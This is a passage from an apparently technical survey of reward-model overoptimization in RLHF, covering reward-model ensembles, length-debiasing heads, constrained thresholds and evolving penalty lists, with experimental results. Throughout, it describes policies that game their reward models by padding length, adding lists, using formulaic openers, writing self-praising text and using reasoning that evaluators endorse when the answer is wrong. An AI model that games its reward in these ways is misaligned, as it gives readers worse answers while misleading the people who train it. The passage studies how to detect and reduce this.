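Adding the quirk raises A's score from 0.9 to 2.4, but B's stays at 1.0, so the minimum rises by only 0.1. The mean still rises by a third as much as A's score. All three combinations give nearly the full reward for length, because the members reward it similarly.

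An ensemble can even make the policy rely more on a feature that the members share. Suppose three reward models each put a weight of 1 on length and 1.5 on a quirk of their own, and all the features are independent and normally distributed. At a fixed $\beta$, training on the mean lengthens answers as much as training on one member. With a KL budget of 0.5 nats, however, average length rises by 0.76 standard deviations under the mean and by 0.55 under a single member, because the policy uses less of the budget on quirks. Quality also rises more under the mean if all the members reward it, so answers may get both better and longer.

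### Different seeds, noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three combinations in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In half the experiments, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

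Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or a variance penalty. With noisy labels, it eventually fell under the plain mean, as one might expect, since a response can still get a high mean score when one member overrates it.

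In PPO training, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding answers that some members overrated.

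These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. Random label flips do not favour any feature, whereas human raters tend to err in the same direction, for example by favouring longer answers. The gold model may also share some of the ensemble's biases, as it may have in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested on human preference data whether a different random seed is enough to make reward models err differently. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. From these they built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining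 seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing conversations as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source, but they often chose different answers. For Reddit posts, two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% if they came from the same run.

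The table compares the mean of each kind of ensemble with the average single reward model. A larger reward model computed the win rates against the policy before optimization. It also produced the scores in the last two rows, which come from PPO training with the smallest reward models.

| Test | Single | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
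| Assistant answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Assistant answers, KL coefficient 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Assistant answers, KL coefficient 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a weaker KL penalty, the single reward models and the ensemble with shared pretraining collapsed, while the ensemble with separate pretraining lost only part of its gain. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the others, so it may share their errors. Judgments by PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, showed more overoptimization in the policies trained with the largest reward models.

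Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores did no better here than taking the mean, and it did slightly worse on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models (88.3% against 90.0%). Conservative rules like the minimum may matter most when reward models are small or their labels are noisy.

### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes that ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not prevent. The assistant wrote far more lists. Reddit summaries became about twice as long, as did the passages they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

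If an ensemble removes the errors unique to each member, the remaining exploits should come from what the members share, mainly their preference data. One might then expect them to involve the features most strongly correlated with reward. The Reddit summaries fit this expectation. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both.

The lists do not fit so well. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained one, yet after training roughly 50% of the model's answers did. A developer who ranked features by how often they appeared in preferred answers would have put lists near the bottom. Equal rates don't prove that the data were neutral, because if answers with lists were worse in other respects, the lists themselves must have helped them to be preferred as often as they were. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest another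 explanation, which is that training pushes answers far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The flaws in the news summaries have yet another cause. Their reward models were trained to predict whether one text follows from another, rather than which of two summaries people prefer. A short summary with no numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so even a perfect measure of factual consistency might score it highly. Adding more reward models of the same kind cannot fix this, because none of them measures informativeness.

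So the surviving exploits need not come from preference data, and correlation with people's choices does not reliably identify them. Correlation with the reward models' scores might. Lists could have scored highly before training even though raters did not favour them, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not report how lists correlated with the scores.

The members also differed somewhat in how they rewarded lists. The share of lists reached about 50% in the policies trained against three of the five members individually, and in the policy trained on the mean of all five. Training on the minimum or adding a variance penalty might have kept the share lower, but the published curves cover only the mean.

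Neither study shows whether an ensemble redirects optimization. Coste and colleagues mainly report gold scores. Eisenstein and colleagues picked five features by hand because these had changed dramatically, and did not check a wider list. Measuring off-target drift, as Lamparth and colleagues define it, would require comparing many features between a policy trained on one member and a policy trained on the ensemble. This could show, for instance, whether answers became more confident as the quirks of individual members lost influence.

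### Why disagreement misses a shared error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of $n$ independently drawn reward models grows, a policy trained on their mean approaches one trained on a reward whose only error is their average bias. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The policy therefore becomes as good as one trained on true quality if the average bias is zero, but not if every model overvalues length.

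Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble of a given size is worth. If $J$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean is as large as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. Under their assumptions about the errors, the bound on how far best-of-n can inflate the winning score shrinks with the square root of $J_{\text{eff}}$. Four independent judges would halve it, while four judges worth 1.5 lower it by 18%.

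The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and they show that noise in a reference model's scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can find a shared error. Suppose all the judges give long answers an extra point. The scores would be the same whether that point was a shared mistake or long answers really were better by that amount. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges, so a variance penalty can't correct the errors they share.

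Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a very weak language model on each of 120 grade-school maths problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the mean score of the five reward models gave a correct answer for 10%, which was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single reward model. None of the other combination rules, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, was clearly better than the mean.

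### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the learning rate, data order and starting checkpoint. Averaging their weights gives a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

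Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can be combined by averaging their weights, which would normally produce nonsense with unrelated networks. The shared pretraining keeps the models close enough that interpolating between two models' weights gives an accuracy at least as high as interpolating between their accuracies. On summarization, the policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to a stand-in for human preferences. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, also delayed the point at which quality collapsed.

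Weight averaging requires reward models that share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models make similar errors. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging keeps what every run has learned and discards wrong labels that individual runs have memorized. They note that tired or confused annotators judge responses by length, bullet points and politeness. This habit affects labels throughout the dataset, so every run can learn the same preference for these features, and averaging should preserve it.

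Reward models with a common base can disagree considerably. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers that share one frozen language model and were trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, though some of this may arise because each layer's scores have an arbitrary zero point. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert networks into one reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers alone. Both kinds of ensemble save computation, but neither gives its members different pretraining or raters.

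### Members that learned from different sources

Training each member on a different group of raters could help under certain conditions. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat each rater's judgment as a weighted sum of hidden features. In this model, given enough variety in the answers and the weights, one can separate true quality from the rest if every rater cares about all the features that make up quality and no spurious feature influences every rater.

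Length could easily violate the second condition, since human raters favour longer answers in more than one dataset. But this preference is an average, and some raters may be indifferent to length. If a developer could identify those raters, a reward model trained on their choices would provide the disagreement that an ensemble needs. Ng and colleagues tested a different case, in which the developer already knows the spurious feature.

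Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, combined evaluators that differed more than those in the earlier experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths and asked four language models, the one being trained plus a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model, whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". This is fairly conservative, because a single evaluator that gives "Yes" a very low probability can lower the average sharply.

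Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward continued to climb, just as it had with a single evaluator. The model had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the answer was wrong. With a single evaluator, this had included repeating the final answer and using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The experiment gave the evaluators no common preference dataset, so their shared weakness must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from similar pretraining text or a general tendency to agree.

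Showing the evaluator a small share of the true answers worked better than adding three more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. True answers expose errors that the evaluators share, which don't show up as disagreement between them. For open questions, a developer would need a substitute, such as a small set of careful human judgments that do not reward length or layout.

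## Scoring several attributes separately

An ensemble combines several judgments of the whole answer. Developers can also split the reward into parts that each score one attribute, such as length, relevance or factual accuracy. They can then discard, cap or reweight each part. If this worked for every exploitable feature at once, they would no longer have to fix one exploit after another.

### A length score to throw away

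Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two final layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. One outputs a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The preference loss uses their sum, so either head can account for an annotator's choice. Two further terms divide the work between them:

$$\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \mathrm{corr}(r_L, \text{length}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|W_Q \cdot W_L\big|.$$

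The correlation term pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to be strongly correlated with it. The other term pushes the heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, to be perpendicular, so that the heads use different information. Chen and colleagues also fix the size of both vectors, because otherwise $W_Q$ could satisfy the constraints by shrinking to zero. They then discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

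This differs from both subtracting a length term and refitting the reward without length. Take the Gaussian model again, with the reward $L + 0.5F + 0.5Q$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between length and formatting. If the length head followed length perfectly, the quality head would be left with

$$r_Q = 0.5\,(F - \rho L) + 0.5\,Q,$$

which keeps only the part of formatting that length does not predict. At $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, average length stays at its reference level and formatting falls from 1.10 to 0.32. Subtracting the length term would have left formatting at 0.50, and refitting would have left it at 1.10. Formatting can still take over if it is more common in short answers. At $\rho = -0.6$, it rises from −0.10 to 0.32.

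The method also discards the part of quality that length predicts. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, and formatting is independent of both, average quality falls from 0.80 to 0.46 at fixed $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues trained their reward models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. The table splits accuracy by whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

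| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, correlation term only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, both terms | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The preference for longer answers persisted even though the correlation nearly vanished. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combined with the models' accuracies, this implies that the one-head model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and the full two-head model in about 73%. Some of that preference may be justified. But Chen and colleagues trained on correlations computed over batches that mix prompts, which has the same weakness as calibrating on pooled responses.

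### Matched lengths and later re-tests

GPT-4 judged the trained policies. Because it tends to favour long answers, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at the same average length. ODIN policies scored higher than policies trained with the one-head reward model at average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, even though the one-head policies had length penalties, capped rewards and a larger search over settings.

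Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with length-penalized ones, at average response lengths between 230 and 260 tokens. They preferred the ODIN policy in every comparison, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. On four standard benchmarks, ODIN and one-head policies with equal response lengths scored less than a point apart.

Chen and colleagues argue that a length penalty is at a disadvantage because its coefficient is constant, while the covariance between reward and length changes during training. The covariance rule supports this argument. But the quality head's scores were trained to be independent of length on the preference data, and they can also come to depend on length as the policy's answers change.

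Two later experiments found no advantage for ODIN. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on WebGPT questions and asked GPT-4o to compare them. The ODIN policy won 28% of its comparisons with the one-head policy, lost 31% and tied the rest. Bu and colleagues compared the policies at the same training step, when the ODIN policy's answers averaged 206 tokens and the one-head policy's averaged 261. Since the ODIN policy nearly matched the other with answers a fifth shorter, it might still have an advantage at equal length.

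The other re-test looks worse for ODIN but is harder to interpret. Lamparth and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues, using a 3-billion-parameter policy, obtained a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with ODIN and 19.0% with an uncorrected reward model. Their ODIN policy also scored below the 17.0% of the model it started from, so their implementation may have failed.

None of these experiments measured how confident or heavily formatted the policies' answers were, so it is unknown whether the quality head shifted pressure onto another feature.

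### Putting length back where it belongs

Bu and colleagues think ODIN removes too much. On WebGPT it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%, because the model failed more often when the preferred answer was the longer one. People want a longer answer to "Explain to me like I'm five" than to a narrow factual question.

Their method, ALBM, keeps both heads and adds a third that looks only at the prompt and outputs a weight $g(x)$:

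$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r_L(x,y).$$

Accuracy rose to 63.2%, one percentage point above the one-head model. The resulting policy won 37% of its comparisons with the one-head policy and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the one-head policy. This was a single training run, and Bu and colleagues give no margin of error.

ALBM makes length exploitable again wherever $g(x)$ is positive, and its answers averaged 30 tokens longer than the starting model's. The reward model also learns $g(x)$ from annotators' choices, so $g(x)$ can reflect their general preference for long answers rather than a particular prompt's need for one.

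Weights that depend on the prompt can also undo a correction made to each attribute separately. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several attributes. Its developers subtract enough predicted verbosity from each attribute's score to make the two uncorrelated, then combine the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The corrected helpfulness score might still be higher for long recipes and for short tax advice, because these opposite effects of length cancel out across the dataset. If the weights count helpfulness more heavily for recipes, the combined reward favours long answers again.

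### Stopping each reward before it misleads

Some attributes are worth rewarding only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) try to keep each component of a reward near its proxy point, the value beyond which raising it lowers true quality.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component of the reward, METEOR, measures how closely the wording of a reply matches what a person said next. The other measures whether the reply has the same intent, such as asking or informing. To estimate true quality, they averaged six other measures of word overlap and variety. They chose these six because optimizing either component eventually lowered them, not because the measures matched human judgment.

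To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one component at a time and recorded both components and quality throughout. They then fitted a surface that predicts quality from the two components and took its highest point. That point differed from the turning points in the separate runs. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the components.

A small calculation shows how correlation can have this effect. Let training raise the two components by $a$ and $b$ standard deviations, and let quality change by $a + b - 0.25(a^2 + b^2)$. Quality is then highest when both have risen by 2. If a developer trains only on the component measured by $a$ and the two have a correlation of $\rho$, then $b = \rho a$ and quality peaks at

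$$a = \frac{2(1+\rho)}{1+\rho^2}.$$

This is 2.4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.8 for a correlation of −0.5. With a positive correlation, the untrained component is still improving when the trained one passes its best value, so the threshold comes out too high. With a negative correlation, the untrained component gets worse throughout, so the threshold comes out too low. The experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues shows that the thresholds have to be found jointly, but they did not vary the correlation, so it doesn't test how the correlation affects the thresholds.

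Their best method then keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each component to equal its threshold $\theta_i$. The training reward is

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(r_i - \theta_i) \;-\; \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The weight $\mu_i$ rises while component $i$ is below its threshold and falls while the component is above it. The weight can become negative, which turns the reward for that component into a penalty.

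Over five seeds, this gave higher final quality than PPO with fixed weights, and quality held up better when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did thresholds from the separate runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single, longer training run, by repeatedly replacing the worst of a few candidate pairs. This used much less computation, although one search ended at a pair that was only locally best.

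The design removes one cause of redirection. Under a fixed KL budget, a policy that can no longer gain from length uses the budget on something else. Here the policy moves only as far as the thresholds require, so it has no leftover budget. In the Gaussian model, a feature that isn't among the components then changes only through its correlation with them.

But the thresholds depend on a measure of true quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. If that measure also overvalues length, the thresholds will allow padding. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model and uses a gold model to measure quality. Because the threshold is uncertain, the paper estimates it several times and uses the most cautious value.

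### When the listed attributes compete

An attribute can get worse even when the reward includes it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues trained a policy with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. According to Lamparth and colleagues, raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter and lowered the factuality and completeness scores. Wu and colleagues interpret this as competition between objectives. The scores come from the same reward models that trained the policy, so readers might not have found the answers less accurate or less complete.

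The covariance rule predicts this kind of result. Suppose relevance and completeness have a correlation of −0.6, since a short answer has less room for irrelevant material and also less room for everything the reader needs. Let the reward be $w$ times relevance plus completeness, with $\beta = 1$. The averages are then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{relevance}] = w - 0.6, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{completeness}] = 1 - 0.6\,w.$$

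With $w = 1$, relevance and completeness are both 0.4 standard deviations above the reference policy. With $w = 2$, relevance rises to 1.4 and completeness drops to −0.2, which is worse than before training. A reader who values both equally is still better off, but for one who cares twice as much about completeness, the total value falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyze the same problem for a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the others if the tasks are substitutes, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on another harder. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the test leaves out. If an important task can't be measured, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus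 for the measurable ones.

In the Gaussian model the analogy is exact, with KL divergence as the cost of effort. The cost of raising two attributes by $m_1$ and $m_2$ standard deviations is

$$\beta\,\frac{m_1^2 - 2\rho\, m_1 m_2 + m_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

Two attributes are substitutes if their correlation $\rho$ among the reference policy's answers is negative, because raising one then makes the other harder to raise. If $\rho$ is positive, rewarding one also raises the other.

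Developers can protect a competing attribute by setting a floor instead of a weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies constrained training, in which the policy maximizes one main objective while meeting a minimum on every other objective. A floor on completeness would have prevented the fall to −0.2 in the example, but it would not prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the completeness score once the floor is met. The thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues are meant to prevent that exploitation.

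### Attributes missing from the list

A rubric divides the reward further. It lists criteria for a prompt, such as whether an answer about taxes mentions the filing deadline, and a judge model marks each one as met or unmet. This makes the reward easier to inspect than a single score. But criteria that reward including something push the policy to keep adding material. Another paragraph may meet one more criterion and will rarely make the answer fail one it already met, unless the rubric also penalizes errors, repetition and padding.

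Umer and colleagues (2026) report that, on four benchmarks, a policy trained with a reward that scores several dimensions of preference beat one trained on a single score. However, Lamparth and colleagues note that the single-score policy was past its stated peak when Umer and colleagues evaluated it, and that they reported only one other feature, length.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an optimizer a proxy that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, so at the limit increasing one requires decreasing another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because anything spent on it could have gone to an attribute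 in the proxy. Overall value can then fall without limit if the losses can outweigh the gains in the listed attributes.

These conditions don't automatically hold for a language model. Under a KL penalty, the covariance rule also applies to omitted attributes, so an omitted attribute declines only if it competes with the listed ones. A strict length limit can create this competition, because a caveat then takes up words that could have earned rubric credit. A length penalty has a similar effect, so adding one to a rubric may make the model more likely to drop whatever the rubric omits.

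Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can reach a better outcome by updating the proxy as the optimizer works. In their model, it is therefore reasonable to keep adding neglected attributes to the proxy, even though each proxy is incomplete. The person must notice each neglected attribute before much damage is done.

### Corrections that name no feature

Some recent methods try to avoid a list. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot anticipate every exploit. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one.

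Three extra terms in the loss shape the split. A compression penalty limits the information in the part that sets the reward. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which encourages the unused part to hold what the other drops. An adversary is trained to predict annotators' choices from the unused part, while the rest of the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

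Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy and better policies in mathematics and dialogue. The reward model was also less sensitive to length and sycophancy, although the training didn't explicitly target either. The reason isn't obvious. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversary should push information about length out of the unused part and into the part that sets the reward. The compression penalty is probably responsible, because it removes cues that improve predictions too little for the amount of information they take up. It might not remove a strong bias that most annotators share.

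Chen and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they designed ODIN. They cite a proof that a model cannot learn to separate such factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions, so they gave the length head an explicit target.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make the opposite criticism of methods without named features. InfoRM, an earlier reward model, compresses its representation but places no constraint on any particular bias, so it cannot guarantee to remove one. Their own method, DIR, requires the developer to name an attribute $b$, such as which of two answers is longer, and maximizes

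$$I(\text{predicted choice};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted choice};\ b).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice, the left-hand term becomes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For the right-hand term, a small network learns to predict $b$ from the reward model's internal representation, while the reward model learns to remove information about $b$ from that representation.

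Mutual information detects dependence that ODIN's correlation can miss. For example, a reward that peaks at medium length may have no correlation with length and still depend on it heavily. But removing all information about an attribute can also remove useful information. If complete answers are usually longer, a representation that shows which answer is more complete also contains information about which is longer. Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting, and report less bias and better policies. Lamparth and colleagues object that the evidence does not distinguish removing bias from generally improving on the tasks.

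*RRM* (2024) targets every feature that does not depend on the prompt. It adds training pairs that shuffle answers between prompts, so that length or layout alone no longer indicates the better answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% with shorter answers, but lowered the reward model's score on reasoning tests from 94.6 to 90.6. The method would probably not remove flattery, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the opinion expressed in the prompt.

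### What a panel of features can certify

Whatever method is used to remove biases, someone has to choose which features to check afterwards. Yang and colleagues checked length and sycophancy, and Li and colleagues checked those and formatting. Neither group checked confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment. Lamparth and colleagues also apply the limit mentioned earlier to corrections for many features: a panel can certify only the features it measures, and less than that if it uses only a fixed test set.

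A panel can still limit how far the remaining features could have moved. In the Gaussian model, suppose the panel explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in the corrected reward among the reference policy's answers to a prompt. With a KL divergence of $K$ nats, a feature uncorrelated with the whole panel can then move by at most

$$\sqrt{2K\,(1 - R^2)}$$

standard deviations from its reference level. At 0.5 nats, this is 0.3 if the panel explains 91% of the variance and 0.87 if it explains only 25%. A developer could therefore judge a panel by how much of the reward it leaves unexplained, as well as by how many features it contains. A large unexplained share isn't necessarily a bad sign, though, because it may contain exploits that nobody has named or the true quality that the reward model was supposed to measure.

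## Penalties written while training runs

A developer who can't list every exploit in advance can extend the list during training. *DR Tulu* describes rubrics that change as the policy does. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that this system kept adding negative rules for exploits as they emerged. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a method they call Dynalize. They recorded every penalty and the step at which it took effect, so their work is the closest existing record of penalizing one exploit after another.

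### How a behaviour gets onto the list

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts half a point for each listed behaviour that a response shows. At training step $t$ the reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of active penalties and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the reward model adds more than half a point for a behaviour, the policy still gains from it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, half a point corresponds to a 62% chance of being preferred.

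Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores and the current penalties. It is told to look for flaws that the higher-scoring responses share and that make them worse for the reader. It can add at most one penalty at a time, and only if the penalized behaviour appears in responses to at least two prompts. Another check rejects proposals that an existing penalty already covers. A smaller model then judges every training response against the whole list. A penalty comes off the list when none of the responses sampled at a step triggers it.

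Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 32 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt. In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other task, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. For comparison, they also trained on each reward model alone.

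### Better ratings, lower reward

Baldo and colleagues estimated true quality in counselling with MindEval, in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For the stories, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which converts a judge model's ratings into a score out of 100. The late averages below cover steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Late average | Step 200 | Late reward-model score |
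|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone led to ordinary overoptimization. With penalties, quality peaked higher and then fell only slightly.

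The late averages for the counselling conversations differed by 0.45 points when GLM 5.2 judged them, and by 0.46 and 0.64 points when two other models judged the same conversations. The other judges were needed because GLM 5.2 had also written the penalties and played the patients, so its scores might have favoured replies that matched its own complaints.

About half of the gain in counselling came from one criterion, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulas. Its late average was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without. Most of the penalties target formulaic replies, so this improvement is close to what they were written to produce. The other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

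Under the outcome scheme, these results are either clean success or success with drift, but the experiment can't show which because Baldo and colleagues checked mainly the behaviours on the list. They also report no comparison with a plain length penalty, which might have produced part of the gain more simply.

### Twenty penalties for counselling

GLM 5.2 found 20 behaviours to penalize in the counselling replies. The most common included telling patients what they had realized before they said so (penalized from step 5), asking several questions at once (step 37), and opening with filler such as "Okay, so" (step 47). These became much rarer once penalized but persisted at low rates until the end of training.

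Rarer behaviours vanished within a few steps, and their penalties came off the list. One was interrupting almost every clause with dashes. Another was reassuring patients, before they had agreed to try an exercise, that it wouldn't be a burden.

The list tended to grow because common behaviours never fully disappeared. If Dynalize checks all 512 responses in a step, a behaviour with a 1% chance of appearing in each response has only about a 0.6% chance of appearing in none of them, so its penalty will usually stay.

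The 20 penalties cover fewer than 20 distinct exploits. Five of them, added between steps 25 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques, even though the method is supposed to reject duplicates. Twelve of the descriptions cite added length as a fault. Baldo and colleagues' instructions to GLM 5.2 listed length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openers as typical exploits, so the list partly reflects what the model was told to look for.

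One pair of replies to a patient who says that irritation "kinda took over" shows how these habits combine. The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay", summarizes the patient's week, brings up a family brunch that morning, and offers three exercises in a bulleted list. The penalized policy briefly asks what the patient did, said or felt as the irritation built up.

### One after another, or all at once?

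Dynalize adds at most one penalty every five steps and instructs GLM 5.2 to skip behaviours already on the list. The dates on the list would therefore suggest that a new exploit appeared soon after each penalty, even if every behaviour had grown at the same time.

Baldo and colleagues tested which behaviours develop without penalties by having both final policies reply to 1,000 new conversations and checking the replies against all 20 descriptions. Over 90% of the replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone showed at least one of the behaviours, and the average was more than four per reply. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. Since the policy trained on the reward model alone never received penalties, earlier penalties cannot have caused its behaviours.

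Without penalties, the average almost tripled during training, so it must have started at roughly one and a half. The penalties therefore seem to have mainly stopped existing habits from spreading.

The word "Okay" provides the most direct evidence. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with it grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share grew in the same way until a penalty on "Okay" itself took effect. That penalty was added to the list at step 47, when five others were already active. If those five had been pushing the policy towards "Okay", the share should have grown faster than it did without penalties.

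The stories also became repetitive when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, without penalties. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the policy's private reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored this reasoning, but under the covariance rule a feature can spread without being scored.

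Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, also found two exploits together in a writing model trained on a reward model without penalties. Its answers were 45% longer than those of a policy trained with pairwise comparisons, and they contained about seven times as much text explaining how well the answer met the request. That text accounted for over half of the extra length, so the two exploits overlapped. The two policies also differed in their training algorithm.

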